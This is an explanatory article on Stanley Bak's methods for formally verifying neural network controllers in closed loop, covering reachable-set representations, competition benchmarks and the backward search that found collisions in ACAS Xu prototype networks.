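# Stanley Bak's work on verifying neural network controllers in closed loop

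## What it means to verify a neural network controller in closed loop

A neural network controller steers a physical system by turning measurements such as position and speed into commands such as a steering angle or an acceleration. Engineers usually train the controller on simulated or recorded behaviour and then test it by running it many times. Verification aims for a stronger guarantee, a mathematical proof that the system stays out of danger from every starting condition in a given range. The proof has to cover the network together with the physical system, which control engineers call the plant, because dangers such as a collision or an aircraft leaving the runway happen to the plant.

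Stanley Bak is a computer scientist who works on such proofs. He received his PhD from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 2013 and then spent several years in the verification and validation group of the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Stony Brook University now lists him as an associate professor.

Bak's motive is that a controller that performs superbly 99.9% of the time may still be unacceptable where safety is at stake, as he writes in *CAREER*, the abstract of a project that the US National Science Foundation is funding until 2028. Testing can find errors but can't rule them out, because an aircraft's position and speed vary continuously and no finite number of test runs can cover the infinitely many starting situations. With testing, Bak says in Stony Brook University's *Verifying Neural Networks to Avoid Air-to-Air Collisions*, "you will never be able to guarantee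 that there are no errors". He instead computes with whole sets of states at once.

### The control loop

A neural network control system runs in a cycle. The network reads the state of the plant and computes a command, which stays fixed for one control period while the plant moves according to its equations of motion. The network then reads the new state and the cycle repeats. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling, Bak and colleagues, 2022) writes the equations of motion as ẋ = f(x, u, w), where x is the state, u the command and w an uncertain disturbance such as wind. Because u is constant during each period, an analysis can treat it as one more state variable whose rate of change is zero.

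Most of the controllers in this literature are small ReLU networks. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This function has two straight pieces, so the network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and within each one the output is an affine function of the input, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. The network is hard to analyse because there can be so many regions. With v neurons, there are up to 2^v patterns of neurons switched on and off.

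### Properties of the network and properties of the loop

An open-loop property concerns a single run of the network, without the plant. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) defines the task as showing that no input in a set X produces an output in a set P of unsafe outputs. A much-studied example comes from the ACAS Xu networks, 45 small networks proposed for a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The property is that the network commands a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

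Proving an open-loop property, which constrains only the network's outputs for given inputs, doesn't prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Bak and Tran (2022) give two reasons in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. First, whether a turn prevents a collision depends on how the aircraft responds to it, which the network's inputs and outputs don't describe. Second, the network runs again a second later and may command something else. A turn can therefore come too late, or the next command can undo it. Violating an open-loop property doesn't prove that the aircraft will collide either, because they may miss each other anyway. A closed-loop property, such as "no collision within 20 seconds", covers the whole sequence of commands and movements.

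An experiment with a car shows how much the two kinds of property can differ. In *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool, Tran, Yang, Bak and colleagues trained a network of five layers with 20 neurons each to keep a car at a safe distance from the car in front. The car in front starts about 60 metres ahead and suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, during which the network makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds. With a linear model of the two cars, the tool proved the system safe when the leading car's initial speed was between 27 and 30 metres per second, and found it unsafe between 24 and 27.

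Then they added friction to the model. The new term was 0.0001 times the square of the speed, which at 30 metres per second comes to 0.09, compared with 10 for the braking command in the same equation. All the speed ranges were now unsafe. The tool reports "unsafe" only after it has found a concrete run that breaks the rule, so these verdicts do not come from loose bounds. Tran and colleagues call the result surprising and attribute it to training the network on the linear model. The network was the same in both cases, so any open-loop property that held for it before the change also held afterwards. No such property could by itself have distinguished the safe system from the unsafe one.

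An open-loop property can establish closed-loop safety if the link between the two is proved separately. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, describes a method called VerSAILLE that does this for aircraft. The user first proves with a theorem prover, without involving any network, that the plant stays safe forever as long as each command obeys certain limits that depend on the state. Checking that the network's commands always obey those limits is then an open-loop problem. The difficulty is finding such limits and proving them sufficient. Most of Bak's work instead directly computes which states the system can reach.

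### Reachable sets, soundness and completeness

The reachable set at a given time contains all states the system can be in at that time, from a given set of starting states and under any allowed disturbance. If the reachable sets up to 20 seconds contain no collision, no collision can happen within 20 seconds. The problem is therefore to compute these sets, which nobody can do exactly for most plants. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *POLAR-Express* that exact reachability is undecidable for general nonlinear systems, so no algorithm can determine it correctly in every case.

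Verification tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly some states that cannot occur. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the reachable set. If it does contain an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, because that state may be one the system cannot reach.

A method is sound if whatever it declares safe is safe, and complete if it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. A method that over-approximates is sound but usually not complete. In the tool that Tran and colleagues describe, the exact solver returns "safe", or "unsafe" with a set of counterexamples. The over-approximate solver returns "safe" or "uncertain", and if the result is "uncertain", the tool runs random simulations to look for a real violation.

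Complete verification takes longer. On the open-loop property about an approaching aircraft, the exact solver settled all 45 ACAS Xu networks in 1,371 seconds, proving the property for 42 and refuting it for 3. The over-approximate solver took 52 seconds, proved the property for 29 and left 16 undecided. These analyses covered only a single run of each network. In a closed loop, the output of one analysis is the input of the next, so any over-approximation error from the first step carries into the second.

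### Star sets

How much slack builds up depends on how a tool represents a set. Much of Bak's work uses star sets, which appear in some of his papers under the name AH-polytopes. A star set has the form

{Vα + c : Cα ≤ d}.

Here α is a vector of free variables, and the inequalities Cα ≤ d confine it to a polytope, a region with flat sides. The matrix V and the vector c map that polytope into the state space. For example, the interval from 1 to 2 is the set of all 1.5 + 0.5α with α between −1 and 1.

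Two operations on these sets are exact, meaning that they involve no approximation and add no extra states. The first maps every state x to Wx + b. Substituting x = Vα + c gives (WV)α + (Wc + b), which is another star set with a new matrix and centre but the same inequalities on α. The second keeps only the states with Gx ≤ g. The same substitution turns this condition into GVα ≤ g − Gc, so it is enough to add these rows to the inequalities and leave V and c unchanged.

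Analyzing a ReLU network takes only these two operations. The weighted sums in a layer are an affine map. For each ReLU, the algorithm checks whether the neuron's input can be both positive and negative over the current set. If so, it splits the set where that input is zero, keeps the value on the positive side, and replaces it with zero on the negative side. Each half is again a star set. A linear plant's motion over one control period with a fixed command is also an affine map, so for a ReLU network and a linear plant, the method can compute the exact reachable set at every decision.

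The drawback is that every cut can double the number of sets, and the cuts continue in each control period. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that the early exact methods had to merge their growing collections of sets into convex hulls or boxes, which often caused large over-approximations. The faster solver of Tran and colleagues similarly replaces all its star sets with one box at each time step.

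### How error builds up

A system with one state variable is enough to show the error a box can introduce. Suppose x starts in [1, 2], the controller is a ReLU network with one hidden neuron, u = −ReLU(x), and the next state is x + 0.5u. Since x is positive, u = −x and the next state is x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so the state halves at each step. The true reachable set is [0.5, 1] after one step and [0.25, 0.5] after two, and keeps shrinking towards zero.

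Now suppose one tool bounds the network's output, another bounds the plant's movement, and they pass only intervals between them. For x in [1, 2], the first tool correctly bounds the command u to [−2, −1]. The plant tool adds half of that interval to [1, 2] and gets [0, 1.5]. In the second step, x lies in [0, 1.5] and u in [−1.5, 0], so the same calculation gives [−0.75, 1.5].

| Step | True reachable set | Set from separate bounds |
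|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] |
| 3 | [0.125, 0.25] | [−1.5, 1.5] |

The intervals in the right-hand column are all sound but nearly useless. Suppose the safety property is that x never becomes negative. The system always satisfies this property, but the analysis can no longer prove it at the second step. The error comes from combinations of x and u that never occur. For example, the lower end of [0, 1.5] comes from combining x = 1 with u = −2, but the controller issues −2 only when x is 2. Because the plant tool receives the command only as an interval, it has to allow for every combination.

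A star set removes the error by writing x as 1.5 + 0.5α. The command is then −1.5 − 0.5α, with the same α, and the next state is 0.75 + 0.25α, which is exactly [0.5, 1]. The step after that gives 0.375 + 0.125α, or [0.25, 0.5]. Because the state and the command share α, each command is applied only to the state that produced it. A closed-loop method has to track this dependence. Tight bounds on the network's output alone are not enough, since the bounds on u in the first step of this example were already exact.

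Splitting the starting set into pieces also helps. Treating [1, 1.5] and [1.5, 2] separately gives a combined range of [0.25, 1.25] after one step, which halves the excess. But for a plant with six state variables, splitting each variable's range in half just once produces 64 pieces. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) lists efficient partitioning as an open problem, especially in closed loop.

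Real tools have made the mistake shown in the table. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) criticises earlier methods that assume the controller could output its extreme values at every state. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes how early combinations of network analysis and plant analysis produced rapidly compounding errors. It attributes much of this to the use of boxes and to what numerical analysts call the wrapping effect. If the true set is a thin diagonal strip, the smallest upright box around it is mostly empty space, and the next step starts from the whole box.

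Star sets preserve the relation between state and command only when the plant is linear. Tran and colleagues say that their star sets preserve this relation, and their claim applies to linear plants, where one set of variables α can describe both state and command. *POLAR* (2021) gives the same tool as an example of an approach that cannot track the relation. That criticism applies to nonlinear plants, for which the tool passes its star sets to a separate analysis of the equations of motion. Keeping the relation through a nonlinear plant requires a representation that can capture curved relations, such as the polynomial zonotopes of Kochdumper and colleagues or the Taylor models of Wang and colleagues, which describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error interval.

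None of these representations eliminates the error, and what remains accumulates from step to step. According to *Vancomycert*, this is why closed-loop tools of this kind give guarantees only for a limited time. System size is also a limit. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) combine the network and the plant into one computation graph that spans all the time steps, to preserve the correlations between them, but they still call scalability the central obstacle.

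## Carrying sets of states forward: polynomial zonotopes and the ARCH-COMP benchmarks

Star sets keep each command attached to the state that produced it only while every step of the calculation is linear. Kochdumper and colleagues lift that restriction with polynomial zonotopes, in which the free variables may also appear as powers and products. A polynomial zonotope contains all points of the form

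c + g₁m₁(α) + … + gₕmₕ(α) + r₁β₁ + … + r_qβ_q,

with every α and β between −1 and 1. The vectors c, g and r are fixed, and each m is a product of powers of the α variables, such as α₁³α₂. One α can appear in many terms, so it can tie several quantities together. Each β appears in only one term and mostly holds leftover error.

The points (α, α²), for example, form a piece of a parabola. No star set can represent this curve exactly, because star sets are convex. Any convex set that contains the curve also contains the point (0, 1), halfway between the curve's two ends.

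### Passing a set through the network

The algorithm works through the network layer by layer. For each neuron it computes the weighted sum, which is exact for polynomial zonotopes just as it is for star sets, and bounds the result between two numbers l and u. If both are positive or both negative, the ReLU is a straight line over the whole range and needs no approximation. Otherwise the algorithm does three things:

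1. It replaces the ReLU on [l, u] by a quadratic g(x) = a₁x² + a₂x + a₃.
2. It applies g to the set. Substituting one polynomial into another gives a polynomial, so the terms in α come through exactly.
3. It computes the smallest and largest values of ReLU(x) − g(x) on [l, u] and adds that range to the set as a new β term.

The third step makes the method sound. However poor the quadratic is, the true output lies inside the enlarged set.

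On the range from −1 to 1, the best straight-line approximation of the ReLU is 0.5x + 0.25, which is wrong by up to 1/4. The best quadratic is 0.5x² + 0.5x + 1/16, which is wrong by up to 1/16. Kochdumper and colleagues use a simpler rule that needs no optimisation: the quadratic g must have zero value and zero slope at the lower bound l, and must equal u at the upper bound u. On [−1, 1] this gives 0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.25, which is between 0 and 1/4 above the ReLU. Shifting the curve down by 1/8 leaves an error of ±1/8, half that of the line. If the neuron's input is α, its output becomes 0.125 + 0.5α + 0.25α² + 0.125β.

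The rule does badly when zero lies close to one end of the range. On [−0.1, 1] its error range is about 0.21 wide, compared with 0.09 for a straight line. Kochdumper and colleagues mention computing several fits and keeping the one with the smallest error. For the smooth S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh, which many controllers use in place of ReLU, they found that a least-squares fit to ten sample points usually works best. They bound its error by checking many closely spaced points. Since the slopes of both functions are limited, the error can't change much between neighbouring points, and the bound is within 0.001 of the true one.

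The drawback is that the sets can grow quickly. A set with h polynomial terms can leave a layer with h + h(h+1)/2 of them, so ten terms can become 65 after one layer and over two thousand after the next. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore simplify the sets between layers, or switch to straight-line fits deeper in the network. Curved sets also make the final safety check harder. A linear program can decide whether a star set touches an unsafe region with flat sides, but no such shortcut exists for polynomial zonotopes in general. *On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes*, a 2023 paper by Huang, Luo, Bak and Sun, addresses this problem.

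### Joining the network to the plant

After the last layer, the algorithm stacks the set of states and the set of commands into a single set, keeping the α variables they share. In the earlier example, the state is x = 1.5 + 0.5α, the command is u = −x and the next state is x + 0.5u. The standard way of combining two sets would give the state and command separate variables and return the loose range [0, 1.5] for the next state. Sharing α gives the true range, [0.5, 1].

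Star sets can also do this, unless the plant multiplies the state by the command. Suppose the next state is x + 0.5xu instead. Substituting gives 0.375 − 0.25α − 0.125α². A polynomial zonotope stores that expression as it is, but a star set cannot store the squared term.

Kochdumper and colleagues then move the joined set forward by one control period, holding the command constant. They use an existing reachability algorithm that treats the plant much as they treat a neuron, replacing the equations of motion with a polynomial plus an error bound. It returns one set for the end of the period and another that covers every moment in between, so the analysis can't miss a collision between two decisions. The verification algorithm then drops the command from the end-of-period set, feeds the resulting set of states to the network and starts again.

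### How well it worked

Kochdumper and colleagues ran the method on ten closed-loop benchmarks with 2 to 12 state variables. On a cruise control system with a tanh network, it took 2 seconds. POLAR and Verisig 2.0, two tools that use Taylor models, took 312 and 1,512 seconds, and two other tools failed. On TORA, where a rotating weight has to steady a cart on a spring, the method took 13 seconds with a ReLU controller, compared with 30 for a tool called Sherlock and 2,040 for JuliaReach. The times for the other tools come from their own publications, so small differences mean little, but a factor of 150 is too large to be explained by hardware.

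The method also failed once, on a tanh controller for a plant with only two state variables. POLAR verified that controller in 3 seconds. The method had a clear advantage only when the network's output went back into the plant. In five open-loop checks of ACAS Xu networks, it took between 0.16 and 0.43 seconds, and Bak's earlier tool nnenum was faster in four.

That fits Kochdumper and colleagues' explanation that other tools lose the link between state and command, or let their error terms grow too fast. JuliaReach's developers describe the first problem themselves. The tool represents the plant's states by Taylor models and the network's by zonotopes, which are simpler sets without powers. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe explain in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (2022) that converting between the two loses dependency information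 in every control cycle, and that the error accumulates quickly.

### The star-set tool NNV

NNV, the MATLAB tool that Bak co-wrote with Tran and colleagues in 2020, uses CORA, a reachability toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, for its separate analysis of nonlinear plants. This analysis is slow as well as less precise. In the cruise control study, analyzing six ranges of starting speed took 84 seconds in total with the linear model and 1,907 seconds when the model included friction.

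NNV is still under development at Vanderbilt University. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes its third version, which also handles graph networks, video inputs and changes to a network's weights. This version also has a mode for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Bak's part in the competition

The main public comparison of closed-loop tools is ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition at the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH). Its category for neural network controllers is AINNCS. Developers run their own tools on shared benchmarks and write up the results together, without ranking anyone. Since 2023 all the tools have run on the same hardware.

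Bak is not an author of any of the category's eight reports from 2019 to 2026, but he contributed through his methods. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) lists three tools: CORA, JuliaReach and NNV. By then, CORA used the polynomial zonotope approach that Bak had helped develop, and Munich researchers had extended the approach to refine its approximations of neurons automatically. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) still includes NNV among its five tools, but NNV did not take part in 2026. Bak and Sanaz Sheikhi also presented a problem of their own at the 2023 workshop, a closed-loop version of ACAS Xu.

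So the competition tests a method Bak co-invented, as implemented in CORA, which other people maintain and tune. CORA's successes are good evidence for the method, but they are not Bak's own results.

### The 2026 results

CORA, JuliaReach, CROWN-Reach and immrax took part in 2026. Several of the 12 benchmarks had more than one version. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) that CORA attempted 23 instances, counting each version separately. It verified 14, falsified 7 and left 2 open. To falsify an instance, CORA looks for a random simulation that breaks the rule and confirms it with a reachability computation, because rounding errors can make a simulation wrong.

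The table shows some of the harder cases for the three tools that, like CORA, hold each command fixed for a control period.

| Instance | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | open |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s | open |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | verified, 2.3 s | verified, 22 s | verified, 7.6 s |
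| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | open | verified, 67 s | verified, 825 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | open | no result | open |

The strongest result for polynomial zonotopes is on the quadrotor benchmark. A network with three layers of 64 neurons must bring the aircraft to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there, within a 5-second horizon of 50 decisions. The starting position and velocity can each vary by 0.4 in every direction. CROWN-Reach had to split this starting set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach could prove the property only when the starting ranges were a hundred times narrower. CORA's lead doesn't extend to the double pendulum, where both of the other tools succeeded by splitting the starting set and CORA reached no verdict.

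In the navigation task, verification time depended heavily on how the controller was trained. A robot has to drive around an obstacle and be in a goal region after 6 seconds. Two networks of the same size can steer it. One was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on individual states, while the other's weights were updated using whole sets of states at once, to make it robust to small uncertainties. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the first network, about 180 times as long as the 2.3 seconds it needed for the second. The plant, property and verification method were the same for both. A designer who can still retrain the controller may gain more from doing so than from using a better verifier.

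Some of the 14 proofs cover less than the benchmark requires. CartPole, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, counts as verified only because CORA shrank the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its width, leaving under 3% of the original volume. VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend, accounts for another three of the proofs and five of the seven violations. Its property should hold for every acceleration a pilot might choose after each instruction, but CORA assumes that the pilot always picks the middle option or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. The five violations are still valid, because one bad sequence of choices is enough to disprove the property.

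### Where the tools stop

The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and 9 outputs. Sasaki and colleagues note that tools can analyse larger networks in isolation, and suspect that the difficulty comes from the repeated exchange between network and plant. CartPole's controller makes 500 decisions, one every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, and each can add error. No tool verified the CartPole benchmark for the full starting set.

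Spacecraft docking stayed unsolved for another year, although its plant is linear and has only four state variables. Sasaki and colleagues blame the safety rule, the only nonlinear one in the competition: the craft's speed may not exceed 0.2 plus about 0.002 times its distance from the target. The small margin at the start may be a second reason. At the nearest corner of the starting set, the distance is 99 and the speed can be 0.396, while the limit is 0.403. That margin is under 2% before the controller acts, so very little over-approximation is enough to spoil the proof. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of starting velocities. CORA had a more basic problem, as its computed set blew up over the 40 seconds even though the simulated runs looked stable.

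The organisers used the same benchmarks and hardware in 2025 and 2026, and the tools entered in both years solved essentially the same instances. The most notable change was in JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum, which fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### CLIPPER

CLIPPER, a newer program by Akinwande and colleagues, appeared in September 2026. It computes linear upper and lower bounds through their combined graph of network and plant. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem and tries again on each part. It can split on whether a neuron is on or off, as open-loop verifiers do, or on the value of a state variable partway through the run. With the same number of pieces, splitting partway through the run gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

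Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from the 2025 competition and count 10 as solved, against 8 for CORA. The 10 include four instances whose properties do not hold, for which CLIPPER computed the reachable sets. Of the eight properties that do hold, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. CLIPPER was much faster on cruise control, taking 0.5 seconds to CORA's 60, but slower on the navigation tasks, one of which took CLIPPER 865 seconds and CORA 265. CORA produced the tightest final sets of any tool on six instances and CLIPPER on two, probably because CLIPPER reports its sets as axis-aligned boxes, which fit badly when the true set rotates.

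No tool in this comparison solved the quadrotor or spacecraft docking benchmarks, although CORA verifies the quadrotor in 33 seconds in the competition. The results differ because Akinwande and colleagues study discrete-time versions of the benchmarks, in which the plant moves in a straight line from one time step to the next instead of following its equations of motion continuously. That changes which properties are true. CORA proves the single pendulum property and two of the TORA properties for the continuous plants, but sampled runs indicate that all three fail in the discrete versions. A discrete-time proof therefore can't replace a proof about the continuous plant, even when the network and the starting set are the same.

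## The ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks: a proof attempt that found collisions

The ARCH-COMP benchmarks start from fairly small sets of states, but an aircraft collision avoidance system has to work for every position, heading and speed at which two aircraft can meet. In 2022 Bak and Tran tried to prove that the ACAS Xu networks keep an aircraft safe over that whole range, but their program found collisions within a minute.

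### The networks and the assumptions

The designers of ACAS Xu stored the best turn commands they could compute in a lookup table. Sheikhi and Bak explain in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (2023) that the table takes up 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware, while neural networks that approximate it need only 5 megabytes. The networks are an early research prototype, so a fault in them does not necessarily exist in the table or in later versions of ACAS Xu.

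Once a second, one of the 45 networks receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. The advisories are to do nothing, or to turn left or right at either 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The choice of network depends on the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine possible values).

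In this analysis, the aircraft collide if they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. The system activates when the intruder is within 60,760 feet, or 10 nautical miles. The protected aircraft, called the drone below, may fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder at 0 to 1,200.

Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the drone carries out every turn instantly and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They also checked for collisions only once a second. A real system would face harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

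### Forward proofs for chosen encounters

Bak had already worked with Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and others to analyse the networks forwards, from the start of an encounter, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*. They used star sets on ten encounters, such as a head-on approach and a chase from behind. They fixed the speeds and headings and left only the drone's starting position uncertain. NNV could handle 100 feet of uncertainty in each direction, or in only one direction for the chase. Bak's tool nnenum could handle 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 in the other, using local linear approximations of the aircraft's movement.

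Both tools found all ten encounters safe. The study used only the five networks for aircraft at the same height, with decisions every two seconds instead of every second. Its journal version, *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023), also reports that every scenario it proposes is safe.

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, covered far more starting positions. They let the intruder start anywhere on a circle 8,000 feet from the drone, with any heading that takes it into the circle, and split these possibilities into 198,764 boxes. In about 12 days of computation, they proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. They could not decide the rest, which were mostly cases where the intruder came from the front left or front right. Their proofs cover every instant, not just one per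 second, but only for a drone flying at 700 feet per second and an intruder at 600. Covering ranges of speeds would have multiplied the number of boxes.

### Rounding the state

Bak and Tran made the problem easier by changing the controller. Their version of the system rounds the state to a grid before each decision, at first with steps of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. The network stays the same, but it can now receive only finitely many inputs, so one can find out what it does by running it on each of them instead of analysing its neurons.

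Jia and Rinard proposed this trick in 2021 for open-loop properties, where they rounded the network's inputs. The ACAS Xu networks take distances and angles as inputs, which are awkward for calculating how aircraft move. Bak and Tran therefore round the positions and velocities of the aircraft, then convert the result into distances and angles.

With these step sizes, the grid still has more than a billion points for each network, and a proof has to follow sequences of decisions, not just single ones. The search therefore starts from collisions and works backwards, so it only has to examine states that could lead to one.

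### Searching backwards from a collision

Only the relative position of the aircraft matters, so the algorithm places the intruder at the origin, flying east. The drone is then somewhere in a circle with a radius of 500 feet, which fits into 4 grid squares. There are 11 ranges for the drone's speed, 12 for the intruder's, 240 for the drone's heading, 5 possible last commands, and 2 cases for whether the aircraft were already at the same height or approaching it. This gives

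4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200

pieces, and the algorithm searches backwards from each one separately.

Bak and Tran can easily compute backward in time because their equations of motion use the two components of velocity rather than a heading angle. With a heading angle, turning flight is nonlinear, since the position depends on the angle's sine and cosine. At a constant turn rate c, the velocity components follow the linear equations v̇ₓ = −c·v_y and v̇_y = c·vₓ. If A is the matrix of the full system for that turn rate, multiplying a state by e^(−A) gives the state one second earlier. This calculation is exact for a star set.

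From each piece, the algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. It moves the set back by one second, using the command that led to it.
2. It lists the grid points that the earlier set touches and runs the networks on them, one network for each advisory that could have come before.
3. It keeps the points where the network returns the required command. At the others the drone would have done something else, so the collision could not have come about that way.
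4. If a kept point is more than 60,760 feet out, where encounters begin, the algorithm has found a path to a collision. Otherwise it goes back another second from the states that remain.

If the earlier set touches nine grid points and the network returns the required command at eight of them, the algorithm cuts the set along the grid and continues with those eight pieces. If the network returns the required command at all nine, the set stays whole, which saves a great deal of work. When a search runs out of states, this proves that the piece it started from is unreachable.

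### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem, soundness, is that the rounded system is safe if none of the searches finds a path. To see why, suppose a path to a collision exists. Its final state lies in one of the starting pieces. The state one second earlier lies in the set the algorithm computes, at a grid point where the network gives the right command, so the algorithm keeps it. The algorithm keeps every earlier state for the same reason, back to the start of the encounter, where it would have reported the path.

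Any path the search finds belongs to the rounded system, and the original system might behave differently. Bak and Tran therefore simulate the original system from a starting state on the path. If the original system avoids the collision, they halve one of the grid steps and search again. Their second theorem is that this process always ends, either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a collision in the original.

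The main case in the proof is a small ball of starting states that all end in a collision after the same sequence of commands. Each second of movement is an invertible linear map, so the ball still has volume when it reaches the collision zone. Once the grid is fine enough, one of the starting pieces fits entirely inside that volume and leads back to a real collision. If collisions happen only at isolated states, the proof relies on 32-bit numbers taking finitely many values. Bak and Tran concede that this case is less practical.

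Bak and Tran call the method complete, but a proof of safety covers only the rounded controller. The original may still be unsafe, because its network can choose a different command between the grid points. A collision confirmed by the simulation, however, is a fault in the original controller.

### The collisions

The first attempt used the coarse grid and the full range of speeds. It usually took less than a minute to find a path whose starting state also led to a collision in the original system. Later attempts with restricted speeds found more. Bak and Tran publish four of these runs in detail:

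| Encounter | Drone (ft/s) | Intruder (ft/s) | Length (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast intruder from the side | 140 | 1,113 | 58 |
| Chase from behind | 114 | 1,100 | 61 |
| Fast drone | 964 | 1,198 | 75 |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | 159 |

In the encounter from the side, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the drone is too slow to get away. A longer range might fix this, though the networks would probably need retraining.

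The chase from behind is more worrying because the system causes the collision. The drone is moving away from the intruder's path when the network commands a right turn, which gradually brings it back. The published starting values imply that the aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if both had flown straight. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had correctly found a chase from behind safe with the drone at 463 feet per second and the intruder at 900, but their result did not cover this case.

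It also exposes a weakness in how engineers usually evaluate such systems. They simulate many encounters with and without the system and compare the number of collisions. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it.

The slow-intruder case points to a specific design fault. Shortly before the collision, the command jumps from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder's position relative to the drone crosses the point directly behind it, where the angle switches from −180 to 180 degrees. One of the network's inputs changes from one end of its range to the other even though the aircraft have barely moved.

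### Where a proof succeeded

Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried restricting the drone to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They used a finer grid, with steps of 250 feet for position and 50 feet per second for speed. The algorithm checked all 3.7 million pieces in about 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe for every intruder speed and all 45 networks.

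This proof is much broader than the earlier ones for single pairs of speeds, but 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, which few drones reach. Checking once a second is also a serious limitation at such speeds, because two aircraft flying towards each other at 1,200 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot width of the collision zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets slightly.

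The proof failed when they lowered the speed range to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. After refining the grid, they found the collision listed in the table at 964 feet per second. It barely counts as a collision, because the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they lost vertical separation.

### Comparison with random testing

To see whether ordinary testing would have found the same problems, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for level flight and another 100 for aircraft approaching the same height. The level-flight batches averaged 17.07 collisions each, or about one in 88,000 simulations. The other batches averaged 0.07, or about one in 21 million.

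Random testing found collisions in level flight, but only in the most extreme encounters. In those collisions, the average speed was 133 feet per second for the drone and 998 for the intruder. Across 150 million level-flight simulations, no collision involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 390. When the aircraft started at different heights, the fastest drone in a collision found by random testing flew at 343 feet per second, compared with 964 for the backward search. However, the test drew its encounters uniformly at random, and a simulation method that steers towards near misses might have done better.

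### Comparison with an earlier proof

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) had proved a similar but simpler system safe. Their HorizontalCAS has 40 networks with half as many neurons per layer as ACAS Xu, and they fixed the aircraft speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. They divided the state space into 74.1 million cells and used a network verifier to find the possible advisories in each, which took 227 CPU-hours. For the same two speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 60.6 seconds.

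The two figures differ by a factor of more than 13,000, but they measure different things. The 60.6 seconds are elapsed time on a server with 128 virtual processors. If all of them were busy throughout, the job took about 2.2 CPU-hours, or roughly 100 times less computation.

The slower method also proves more, because it covers the actual networks at every point of every cell, whereas the faster one covers a rounded controller. The slower method can include uncertainty too, but when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed position errors of up to 5%, the network analysis took about a hundred times longer and they could no longer prove safety. They also tested delayed pilot reactions on the related VerticalCAS system. A three-second delay made collisions possible in the analysis because the network kept reversing its advice. They could prove safety again after adding a rule against repeated reversals.

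### The benchmark that followed

Sheikhi and Bak turned the problem into eight benchmarks for other tools. The easiest vary a single quantity, such as the intruder's starting distance, and the hardest varies all of them. They judged the hardest to be too difficult for the tools available in 2023. Random simulations of level flight already show that collisions happen, in about eight of every million runs. The challenge is to analyse the original networks over the whole range without rounding.

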